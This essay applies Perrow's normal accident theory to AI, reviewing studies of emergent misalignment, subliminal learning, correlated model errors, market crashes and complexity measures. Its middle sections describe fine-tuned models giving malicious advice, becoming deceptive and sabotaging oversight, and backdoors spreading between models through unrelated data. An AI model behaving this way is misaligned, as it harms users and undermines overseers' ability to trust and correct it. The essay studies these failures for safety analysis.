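At Three Mile Island, operators had only indirect information about the water level in the core because no instrument measured it. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network exactly, but their information about what it is doing is still indirect, because none of these values is labeled with its meaning, such as "about to mislead the user". The operator of a deployed model usually sees only its answers, because the company that owns the model keeps the weights.

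The conclusion about feedback would change if the network ran for longer. The model writes each part of a long answer based on the text before it, so it may build on an early mistake. When the model also acts on the world through tools, the feedback loop runs through those tools and is a property of the deployment.

Trained neural networks clearly show six of the eight indicators of interactive complexity, but the count is weak evidence. The indicators are only signs that failures might interact in hidden ways, and three of the six (proximity, common-mode connections and interconnected subsystems) describe nearly the same fact, that everything in a network shares the same machinery. Experiments that change one thing in a network and look for changes elsewhere are better evidence.

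### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

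The effect is real, but smaller than the best-known figure of 20 percent misaligned answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure came from eight questions the original team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern beyond code. They had GPT-4o generate bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 questions from each field. Every copy became broadly misaligned. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ways to get money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading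 the training data. Misalignment also appeared when the team rewarded a model for wrong answers without giving it any examples. The effect was weaker in a more realistic setting, where models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models whose weights anyone can download on insecure code, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both runs, and both were among the largest, with more than 200 billion weights. Three more became misaligned in one of the two runs. But other data can affect smaller models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, with about 70 billion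 weights, went from no misaligned answers to 40.7 percent after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

Two models with the same rate of bad behavior may misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They used 3,202 questions and prompts, leaving out any that fell within the subject of the fine-tuning. Models with nearly identical overall scores often had very different scores on the eight behaviors. A company that tracked one safety score after each round of fine-tuning could therefore miss a change in what its model was likely to do wrong.

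These experiments are good evidence of hidden connections. Nobody designed a link between insecure code and hostility to humans, and Betley and colleagues found it by accident. The experiments are weaker evidence of interactive complexity, because a single deliberate change caused all the effects, whereas a system accident combines several failures that would each be manageable alone.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

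Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues also reported in 2025, is stranger. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student names cats as its favorite animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

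The trait can also be harmful. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behavior, passed between models in the same way. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded slowly over later generations.

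In Perrow's terms, this resembles the oil that seeped from the cargo tank of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* into its engine room. The developer's filter between the two models works as designed, but the trait gets through by a route the filter was not built to block, in training data where a reader would find only numbers.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. LoRA, the method named in their title, is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of added numbers. A setting called rank determines how many numbers are added. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of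 its answers before fine-tuning. Afterward, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent when the system prompt matched the one used in fine-tuning, and in 12.9 percent when the prompt was empty.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts much of this. In its experiments, on models that had not yet had chat training, subliminal learning did not require LoRA, nor did it require the teacher and student to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Yet *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), published a couple of months earlier, offers a theory of why the teacher and student must share starting weights. Different models and setups may account for some of the conflict. For now, researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs, which makes it hard for developers to prevent.

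### Predicting, probing and repairing a network

Researchers can rerun a neural network as often as they like to see what a change would have done, which Perrow's operators could not do at Three Mile Island. They can copy the network, feed it the same text again, switch off one piece and compare the results, all without danger to anyone. Nief and colleagues traced most of a student model's preference for cats and eagles to the word "Qwen", the model's own name in the system prompt. Most of the effect remained when the fine-tuned additions were active only where the model was processing that word, and most of it disappeared when they were active everywhere else.

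This advantage belongs mainly to researchers who have the weights and enough time. Companies that rent a model over the internet cannot inspect its internals, and even Schreiber and Goldstein could not examine GPT-4o partway through fine-tuning. An operator may lack both access and time during an accident.

Networks also tolerate a good deal of internal damage. Developers routinely round the weights to fewer digits so that a model will run on cheaper hardware, and it usually performs almost as well. At Three Mile Island, a single valve in the wrong position had a much larger effect. But small changes to a network's inputs or training data can also have large effects. Williams and Yampolskiy note that changing one pixel can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can, as with the insecure code, change a model's behavior in almost every context.

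Emergent misalignment is partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts got the most malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

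The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 similar prompts before calculating it and reported the result from the best-performing layer of the network. A correlation of this size accounts for roughly half of the variation in those averaged scores, and predictions for single prompts would be worse. The method predicts where misalignment will appear once a developer has fine-tuned on harmful data, but it would not necessarily have warned anyone that fine-tuning on insecure code would cause misalignment.

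The effect is often avoidable too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning and found that most had learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. Perrow allowed for this kind of progress, since he thought many industrial processes had probably been complex and tightly coupled at first, until experience and better design removed the unsuspected interactions.

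Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity means, has made the most progress on this behavior. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of the 2.1 million features they had identified, they picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They turned each of these up and down and found the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful corresponded to a toxic persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure-code training.

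Other attempts to control misalignment in this way have had mixed results. Steering the misaligned Llama model toward honesty cut its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. Li and colleagues extracted a supposed misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a copy trained on bad medical advice made the copy more misaligned. They take this as evidence that no single misalignment direction carries over from one fine-tuned model to another. Domingues and colleagues say the cause of emergent misalignment is still contested.

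Researchers can predict about half of the pattern in one setting, suppress about half of the bad behavior in another, and name a few of the features responsible in GPT-4o. These results all concern a single kind of behavior that researchers produced on purpose, so they do not measure how much of a model's overall behavior anyone can explain, and there is no reason to think that share is large. Interpretability tools can also mislead, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a system that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a false explanation.

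### A poorly understood component

On this evidence, a trained network is better described as a single poorly understood component than as a complex system in Perrow's sense. Its internal connections are dense and often surprising, but in the experiments, one cause has many effects, and the component that fails is always the whole network. Fine-tuning on insecure code is more like making every valve in a plant from a bad batch of steel than like the four separate failures at Three Mile Island.

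*Unsafe at any AUC* objects that treating a large general-purpose model as a single component may seem to reduce the number of interactions, but hides a vast array of components, inputs and human decisions inside one box. The objection is right about how people make networks. Training involves datasets, filters, other models, contractors and deadlines, which can interact in ways that nobody planned. In subliminal learning, for example, one model's trait passes through a working filter into another model. But developers usually have time to test the result, go back to an earlier copy or cancel the release. If they miss a problem, they deploy a flawed component.

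Describing a network as a complex system or as a component of one affects both where the second premise holds and which accidents the theory covers. If networks were complex systems in themselves, the premise would hold for every deployment, including the photo sorter, and the only remedy would be to build networks that people understand better. If a network is a component, the premise has to be shown for each deployment, because it depends on how the deployment connects the network to tools, people and other software, which a designer can change. A network could also cause a disaster because its makers were wrong about how it would behave, without any interaction between failures. Such a disaster would be closer to the accidents that the sociologist John Downer attributes to mistaken knowledge.

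The dense connections inside a network still matter because they can link parts of a deployment that look separate. Suppose a company uses one model to write software, review the code and watch the logs for signs of trouble. These appear to be three subsystems, two of which exist to catch mistakes in the first. But if the company fine-tunes the model to change how it writes code, the reviewing and monitoring may change too, and no diagram of the deployment would show why.

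## Tight coupling: automated speed and reliance on a few models

Interactive complexity leads to system accidents only when people have too little time to work out what went wrong. The third premise of the argument about AI is that some deployments leave too little time. This could happen because automated systems act faster than people do, or because systems in many places rely on the same few models and go wrong together.

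### Speed and slack

Tight coupling depends on whether the people in charge have time to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop it before it does irreversible damage. Speed alone does not make a system tightly coupled. A language model can write a page in seconds, but the page does no harm while it sits in a drafts folder. Perrow's five signs of tight coupling give different results for three common ways of using a model.

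| Sign of tight coupling | Chatbot whose answers a person reads | Agent that can change live systems | Agents that deal with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | An answer waits until someone uses it | Each step starts when the last one ends, unless the owner requires approval | An agent that waits may lose the deal |
| Steps come in a fixed order | The reader can check, skip or ask again | Often flexible, though a backup has to come before a deletion | One agent's output is the next agent's input |
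| Only one method works | The reader can look the answer up | People can do the job by hand, if they still know how | The other side may accept only automated requests |
| There is little slack | The reader's time and doubt | Limits on what the agent may spend or delete | Competition pushes firms to cut it |
| Buffers have to be built in | The reader can improvise | Backups and undo functions must already exist | All sides must agree on pauses and limits beforehand |

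A chatbot is loosely coupled as long as the user reads its answers before using them. Someone who pastes them into a tax return unread removes the main buffer, much as operators do when they approve requests out of habit.

An agent with write access, meaning permission to change files, databases or settings, can be tightly or loosely coupled to the system it changes. The owner decides which, because the same model can be set up either way. If it works directly on a company's customer database, a mistaken deletion takes effect at once. If it works on a copy that someone checks before it replaces the original, the same mistake is an incident at most.

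Owners have less control when agents deal with one another. A company can make its own agent wait for approval, but it cannot slow other companies' agents and may lose business by waiting. Automation can also remove slack without anyone intending it. Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, a magazine essay from 2023, gives the example of an AI system told only to maximize a factory's output. It would keep no reserve stocks, because they cost money and add nothing to output until a supplier fails. A manager could tell the system to value reserves, but would first have to think of the need for them.

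Programs have traded with each other in financial markets for decades. They are much simpler than today's AI agents, but regulators have investigated two of their accidents in enough detail to show how quickly the trouble developed compared with how quickly people responded.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, with markets already nervous about Greek government debt, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and MarketWatch's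 *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They soon wanted to sell them but, with few other buyers, traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

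At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

Meanwhile, a second crisis had started in individual stocks. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was going on. Staff wondered whether their price data was wrong, and some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many firms stayed out of the market until they knew more. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Prices were mostly back to normal by about 3:00 p.m., and the exchanges canceled the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 in all.

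No program malfunctioned. Nancy Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in which every part does what its designers specified and the harm comes from how the parts interact. The crash meets Perrow's definition only if choosing a program that ignored price counts as a failure. The tight coupling is easier to establish, because the E-Mini fell to its lowest point in less than five minutes, while traders needed many minutes to work out what was happening.

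Some of that tight coupling was avoidable. The same fund group had earlier made a sale at least as large, using people as well as programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell. On May 6 the program sold that many in 20 minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined trading records that identified each account and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could.

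The exchange's pause stopped everyone in one market at the same moment and gave buyers time to return. Each trading firm's pause protected that firm, but together these pauses removed the buyers that everyone else was counting on. Perrow had warned that safety devices create new interactions, and these devices did so even though every one of them worked.

### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the causes of the loss back to 2003.

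In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. In 2005 programmers moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code.

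When the market opened on August 1, orders that used the switch reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept buying and selling. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Knight's staff had a chance to catch this before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the open. Senior staff then saw a large position building up almost at once. But it was in an account that held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from, and their risk monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy. While the system kept trading,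 technicians tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

By Perrow's 1984 definition this looks like a system accident. The old code and the untested change to it were harmless while the code went unused, and reusing the switch would have been harmless if the technician had updated every server. Knight's staff could not understand how these mistakes had combined until it was too late. By Perrow's later and stricter definition it was not a normal accident, because Knight had not tried very hard to be safe. The SEC concluded that a simple check by a second person could have averted it. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data in the live market, and had responded by fixing only that problem.

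The 45 minutes are the more useful part of the story for AI. Knight's staff noticed the trouble quickly, but nobody had told them when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to understand it first. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders before anyone understood the problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At the average rate Knight built up its positions that morning, the account would have passed the limit in about one second.

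Knight's trading system was tightly coupled largely because Knight had left out automatic shutdowns, which one of its trading groups already used for some strategies. This counts against the idea that tight coupling is inherent in the technology. A firm that gives an AI agent access to live systems can also choose whether to include automatic shutdowns.

### AI agents in markets and power grids

Few financial firms have given AI agents much freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, published in October 2026. Among the firms that answered the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 percent used agents that could act within set limits, and 22 percent had systems with conditional autonomy. Only 2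 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents handle.

According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the risks will probably grow, "potentially rapidly". In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, explains that agents responding in similar ways to the same trigger could amplify market swings. She considers it unrealistic to keep a person in the loop for every action an agent takes, and raises the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

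Bank runs are a clearer example of how agents could tighten coupling. In an ordinary run, customers have to hear the rumor, believe it and move their money, and many never do. Their slowness and inaction are an unplanned buffer. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that even legitimate agents acting for retail customers could speed up runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. Every agent in such a run might be doing what its owner wanted. The harm would come from all of them acting at once, as in the flash crash.

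These are warnings about what could happen, and no one has yet reported a crash or a run that AI agents caused. Traders also have a reason to avoid thinking alike, because a strategy that everyone follows soon stops making money. Central banks have started to test what makes AI agents herd. In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, put agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Real traders' agents may behave differently, since firms will give them different data and instructions.

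Power grids have less room for delay than markets, because no one can pause the demand for electricity while operators decide what to do. They have to match supply to demand second by second, and a disturbance in Atlanta can affect the grid's frequency in Albany. But grids also allow substitutions, such as using a hydroelectric plant in place of a coal plant when demand is low.

AI's electricity use has already affected the grid. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. Backup systems at data centers in the area protected their computers by disconnecting from the grid, typically after three dips within a minute. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, dropped off almost together, which left the grid with too much power. Operators got the voltage under control without a blackout,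 but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, reported in January 2025 that they had not anticipated such a loss of demand.

No AI system made a decision in the Virginia event, and the data centers also ran plenty of non-AI software. But Perrow classed power grids as linear, and this kind of unfamiliar interaction would move them toward the complex side of his chart. The devices that caused the event protected their owners but harmed the shared system, as the trading firms' pauses did in 2010. AI agents that control equipment could do the same. If the agents in a million homes ran on one model and all began charging cars as soon as the price dropped, demand on the grid would jump all at once.

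### Dependence on the same supplier

Perrow counts common-mode connections among the signs of complexity. When many organizations depend on one model, it links otherwise unrelated hospitals, banks and shops, so trouble can appear in places that no one thought of as connected. Sharing a model also tightens coupling, because when the model fails, the organizations fail at the same moment and none of them can cover for the others.

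Ordinary software shows how widely a single fault can spread when many organizations rely on the same product. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software, which runs deep inside Windows on the computers of airlines, banks and hospitals. Machines crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

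In Perrow's terms this was probably a component failure accident, since one bad file crashed every machine in the same way. It reached so many machines because CrowdStrike sent updates of this kind to all its customers at once instead of trying them on a small group first. A company that hosts a model can likewise change it for every customer overnight. A bad change would be easier to repair than CrowdStrike's, because the company could restore the old version from one place, but it would be harder to notice. A crashed computer is obvious, but if a model gets slightly worse at reading contracts, its summaries will look much the same.

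In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued that natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks all do more damage where hazardous materials, people or corporate power are concentrated, and that breaking up these concentrations would protect against all three. He included software, and criticized the world's dependence on Microsoft. This argument does not rely on his theory of normal accidents, because even a fault that is easy to understand can become a catastrophe if enough people depend on the part that fails. So it applies to AI whether or not AI systems are hard to understand.

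### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose ten firms each use an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is about once in twenty million times the age of the universe. If all ten firms use the same model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 percent, or three or four times a year.

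In both cases, ten firms with a 1 percent daily chance of failure average one failure every ten days among them, so a firm that looks only at its own record cannot tell the two cases apart. Real firms probably fall between the two, so the table adds a case in which the firms use different systems but one in twenty of each firm's failures comes from a cause that hits all ten.

| | Independent systems | One failure in twenty shared | One shared model |
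|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 9.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.05% | 1% |

The middle column is the most important. Most days in it look almost the same as they would under full independence, but all ten firms fail together about once every five and a half years. Buying from ten suppliers gives little protection against a total failure unless the suppliers have almost nothing in common.

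As the second row shows, sharing a model also reduces the share of days on which any firm fails from nearly 10 percent to 1 percent. Whether this outweighs the harm of all ten failing together depends on what the firms do. If they are online shops, ten separate failures are about as bad as one failure of all ten. If they process card payments, failing together is worse, because customers can switch when one firm fails but not when all ten do.

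### How alike the models are

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

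In the first collection, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Guessing among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, though neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

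These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but the ten-firm calculation depends on how often both are wrong at once. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. A wrong option may tempt people and models alike, and if the official answer is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to make the same error. This last effect would be strongest for the most accurate models, so it could explain part of the trend.

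A second experiment avoids some of these problems by looking at consequences. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A company that has one model check another's work can therefore expect the checker to miss many important mistakes, even if the two models come from different suppliers.

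Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would have been 0.75 to the twentieth power, or about 0.3 percent. If they had all used the same ranking, it would have been 75 percent. When each firm picked a model at random from the set, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, and good recruiters would have rejected them too. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg, who argue that applicants can gain on average when firms agree, because those who get offers have more choice.

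Evidence on how many suppliers there are is patchier. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of British financial firms, the top three outside model providers accounted for 44 percent of those that firms named, and the top three cloud providers for 73 percent. These shares measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much of their work depended on it. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's concern that traders could come to use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. *ECB ve Fed'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, reports a similar warning from Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, that euro area banks depend on a few outside technology providers. Counting suppliers can also be misleading because two models with different names may run in the same data centers, and a cloud outage would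 then stop both.

### Substitutes, better models and circuit breakers

Many companies could replace their model much more easily than a nuclear plant could replace its reactor. Suppliers offer their models through similar interfaces, and software can send a request to a second model when the first does not reply. This helps when a model is unavailable, but if all the users of a popular model switch to the runner-up during an outage, the runner-up may not have enough computing power to serve them. Switching also does little about mistakes that both models make, and evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that many mistakes are shared.

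Relying on one model could also be safer, because a model that everyone uses gets more testing and its maker can afford better engineers. If the shared model in the ten-firm example failed on 0.1 percent of days instead of 1 percent, the average number of failures would fall by a factor of ten, and all the firms would fail together about once every three years. Ten online shops should probably accept that, but ten payment companies might not if a day without any card payments did far more than ten times the damage of a day with one company down. More testing also does not guarantee fewer shared failures, since testers can look only for problems they have thought of.

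Circuit breakers are the best reply to the claim that automated systems move too fast for people. The five-second pause in Chicago was automatic and worked before anyone understood the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more circuit breakers, with an orderly procedure for reopening. Regulators had come to the same view. Within months of the crash, American exchanges began a trial program that paused trading in a covered stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes. Knight's losses show how much a firm can lose without an automatic limit on its trading. An AI agent could have similar limits on how much it spends, how many records it deletes, or how many messages it sends in an hour.

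These limits weaken the third premise, because they let people stop trouble they do not yet understand. They work best when someone can measure the trouble, as a price or a number of orders, and when stopping is safe. A market can pause for five seconds with almost no harm. The reactor at Three Mile Island also stopped automatically, within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat, and most of the damage came after the shutdown. An AI agent that sends out ambulances is more like the reactor, because switching it off helps only if dispatchers are ready to take over the calls.

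## Measuring complexity and coupling in AI systems

Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgment, without a scale that others could use to reach the same positions. *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2003) quotes two critics of this method. Kates wrote in 1986 that without clear criteria Perrow's examples seemed "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective", and Hopkins made a similar complaint in 1999.

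Perrow changed his own rating of marine transport. His chart shows it as tightly coupled with linear interactions, but his later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists it as tightly coupled and complex. Ratings of AI also conflict. UNIDIR called machine learning systems tightly coupled, while Bianchi and colleagues called the AI of their time loosely coupled, in an essay that also contains the claim that AI systems fulfill Perrow's criteria exactly.

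Hindsight makes complexity and coupling harder to rate. An accident report describes a chain of events that nobody expected, so almost any system looks complex to someone who has just read one. If people rate systems only after they fail, no accident can count against normal accident theory. Raters would have to rate systems before an accident, using a method that others could replicate.

### Wolf's refineries

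Frederick Wolf noted in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that very few people had tested Perrow's theory. Sammarco describes the test in Wolf's 2000 doctoral dissertation, which covered 36 petroleum refineries between 1992 and 1997.

Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. At the points where they meet, which he called nodes, staff monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. He estimated how many states each quantity could be in and multiplied all these numbers together:

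C = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of quantity k at node j of process i, and C is the largest number of states the whole refinery could be in. If a node has three quantities that can each be low, normal or high, it has 27 states, and ten such nodes together have about 206 trillion. C is useful only for ranking refineries.

Wolf measured coupling by type of process. Because the steps of a continuous process run in a fixed order with little slack, he classed continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch and semi-continuous ones. Refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

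This supports Perrow, but the index grows with size whether or not the parts interact. Two refineries would have a joint index equal to the product of their separate ones even if no failure could spread between them. Bigger refineries also have more valves and seals to leak, so releases could rise with the index even if failures never combined. And a release from a single corroded pipe counts the same as one that baffled the operators. Perrow thought system accidents were a small minority, so a count of all releases may be a poor measure of them.

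A second study, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), covered 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and its record of accidental releases. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. The link fits Perrow's account of slack, but it also fits the opposite view, that well-run organizations can prevent accidents, because a refinery with more money can also afford better maintenance and training.

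### Sammarco's lighting system

John Sammarco was an electrical engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health who worked on mining machines. Some computer-controlled machines had moved unexpectedly and injured or killed miners. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) wanted measures of complexity that designers could calculate from a system's written requirements before building it.

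He turned the requirements into a dependency graph, in which each variable is a point and arrows connect variables that depend on one another. Of the thirteen attributes he took from Perrow, he chose three that the graph can show: interconnection, common-mode connections, and multiple controls. He proposed fifteen counts as proxies for them, such as the number of independent paths through the graph and the number of arrows entering or leaving a point.

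Sammarco tested whether these counts reflected users' experience by having 32 volunteers operate a simulated office lighting system, which adjusted the lights to daylight and to whether anyone was in the room. Each volunteer used a more complex version and a simpler one, and rated how predictable, observable and usable each was on a scale from 1 to 5. He dropped four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks, contradicting observers' notes. For the first set of tasks, the median rating for predictability was 2.42 for the complex version and 4.38 for the simple one. Five of the fifteen counts were linked to the ratings, though his threshold was a correlation of only 0.25. The count of independent paths had the strongest link.

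This comes closer than Wolf's index to what Perrow meant, because it tests whether the people running a system can follow what it is doing. But the volunteers carried out typical tasks and never had to deal with several failures at once. All of them worked at Sammarco's own institute, most as technical staff. He did not measure coupling, and he says the counts alone cannot predict outcomes. His method would also be hard to apply to a language model, because no written requirements specify what each of its answers depends on.

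### A framework for AI

Williams and Yampolskiy designed their framework for AI specifically. The analyst first lists the targets, meaning the things that the AI's output can affect. In a chemical plant the target could be a valve, the flow through it, or the reaction downstream, and the analyst should try several because each has different consequences. The analyst then makes these ratings:

| What the analyst rates | Scale |
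|---|---|
| How soon the AI's output affects the target | Seconds, minutes, hours and so on |
| How well people can observe the system's internal state | 0 to 5 |
| How much attention operators pay | Hours a day, or the time between checks |
| How easily operators can correct a failure | 0 to 5 |
| The most damage a malicious person could do by taking control of the AI | Money, lives and other harm |
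| Coupling | Low, medium or high |
| Interactions | Linear, moderate or complex |
| Energy in the system, and the gap between how widely people use the technology and how well they understand it | Low, medium or high for each |
| The AI's autonomy, goal complexity, ability to escape its limits, and resemblance to a person | 0 to 3 for each |

A lookup table turns coupling and interactions into a risk of system accident:

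| Coupling | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A set of rules then turns the ratings into recommendations. If the AI acts quickly and people either cannot see much of what it does or pay little attention, the owner should add monitoring. If operators cannot easily correct a failure and cannot take the system offline, they need a backup that does not use AI. If the system accident risk is medium or higher, the owner should simplify the parts around the AI and put them under more central control. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend conventional safeguards and human oversight where the AI could do a lot of damage, and an ethics committee where it could seriously harm bystanders or future generations.

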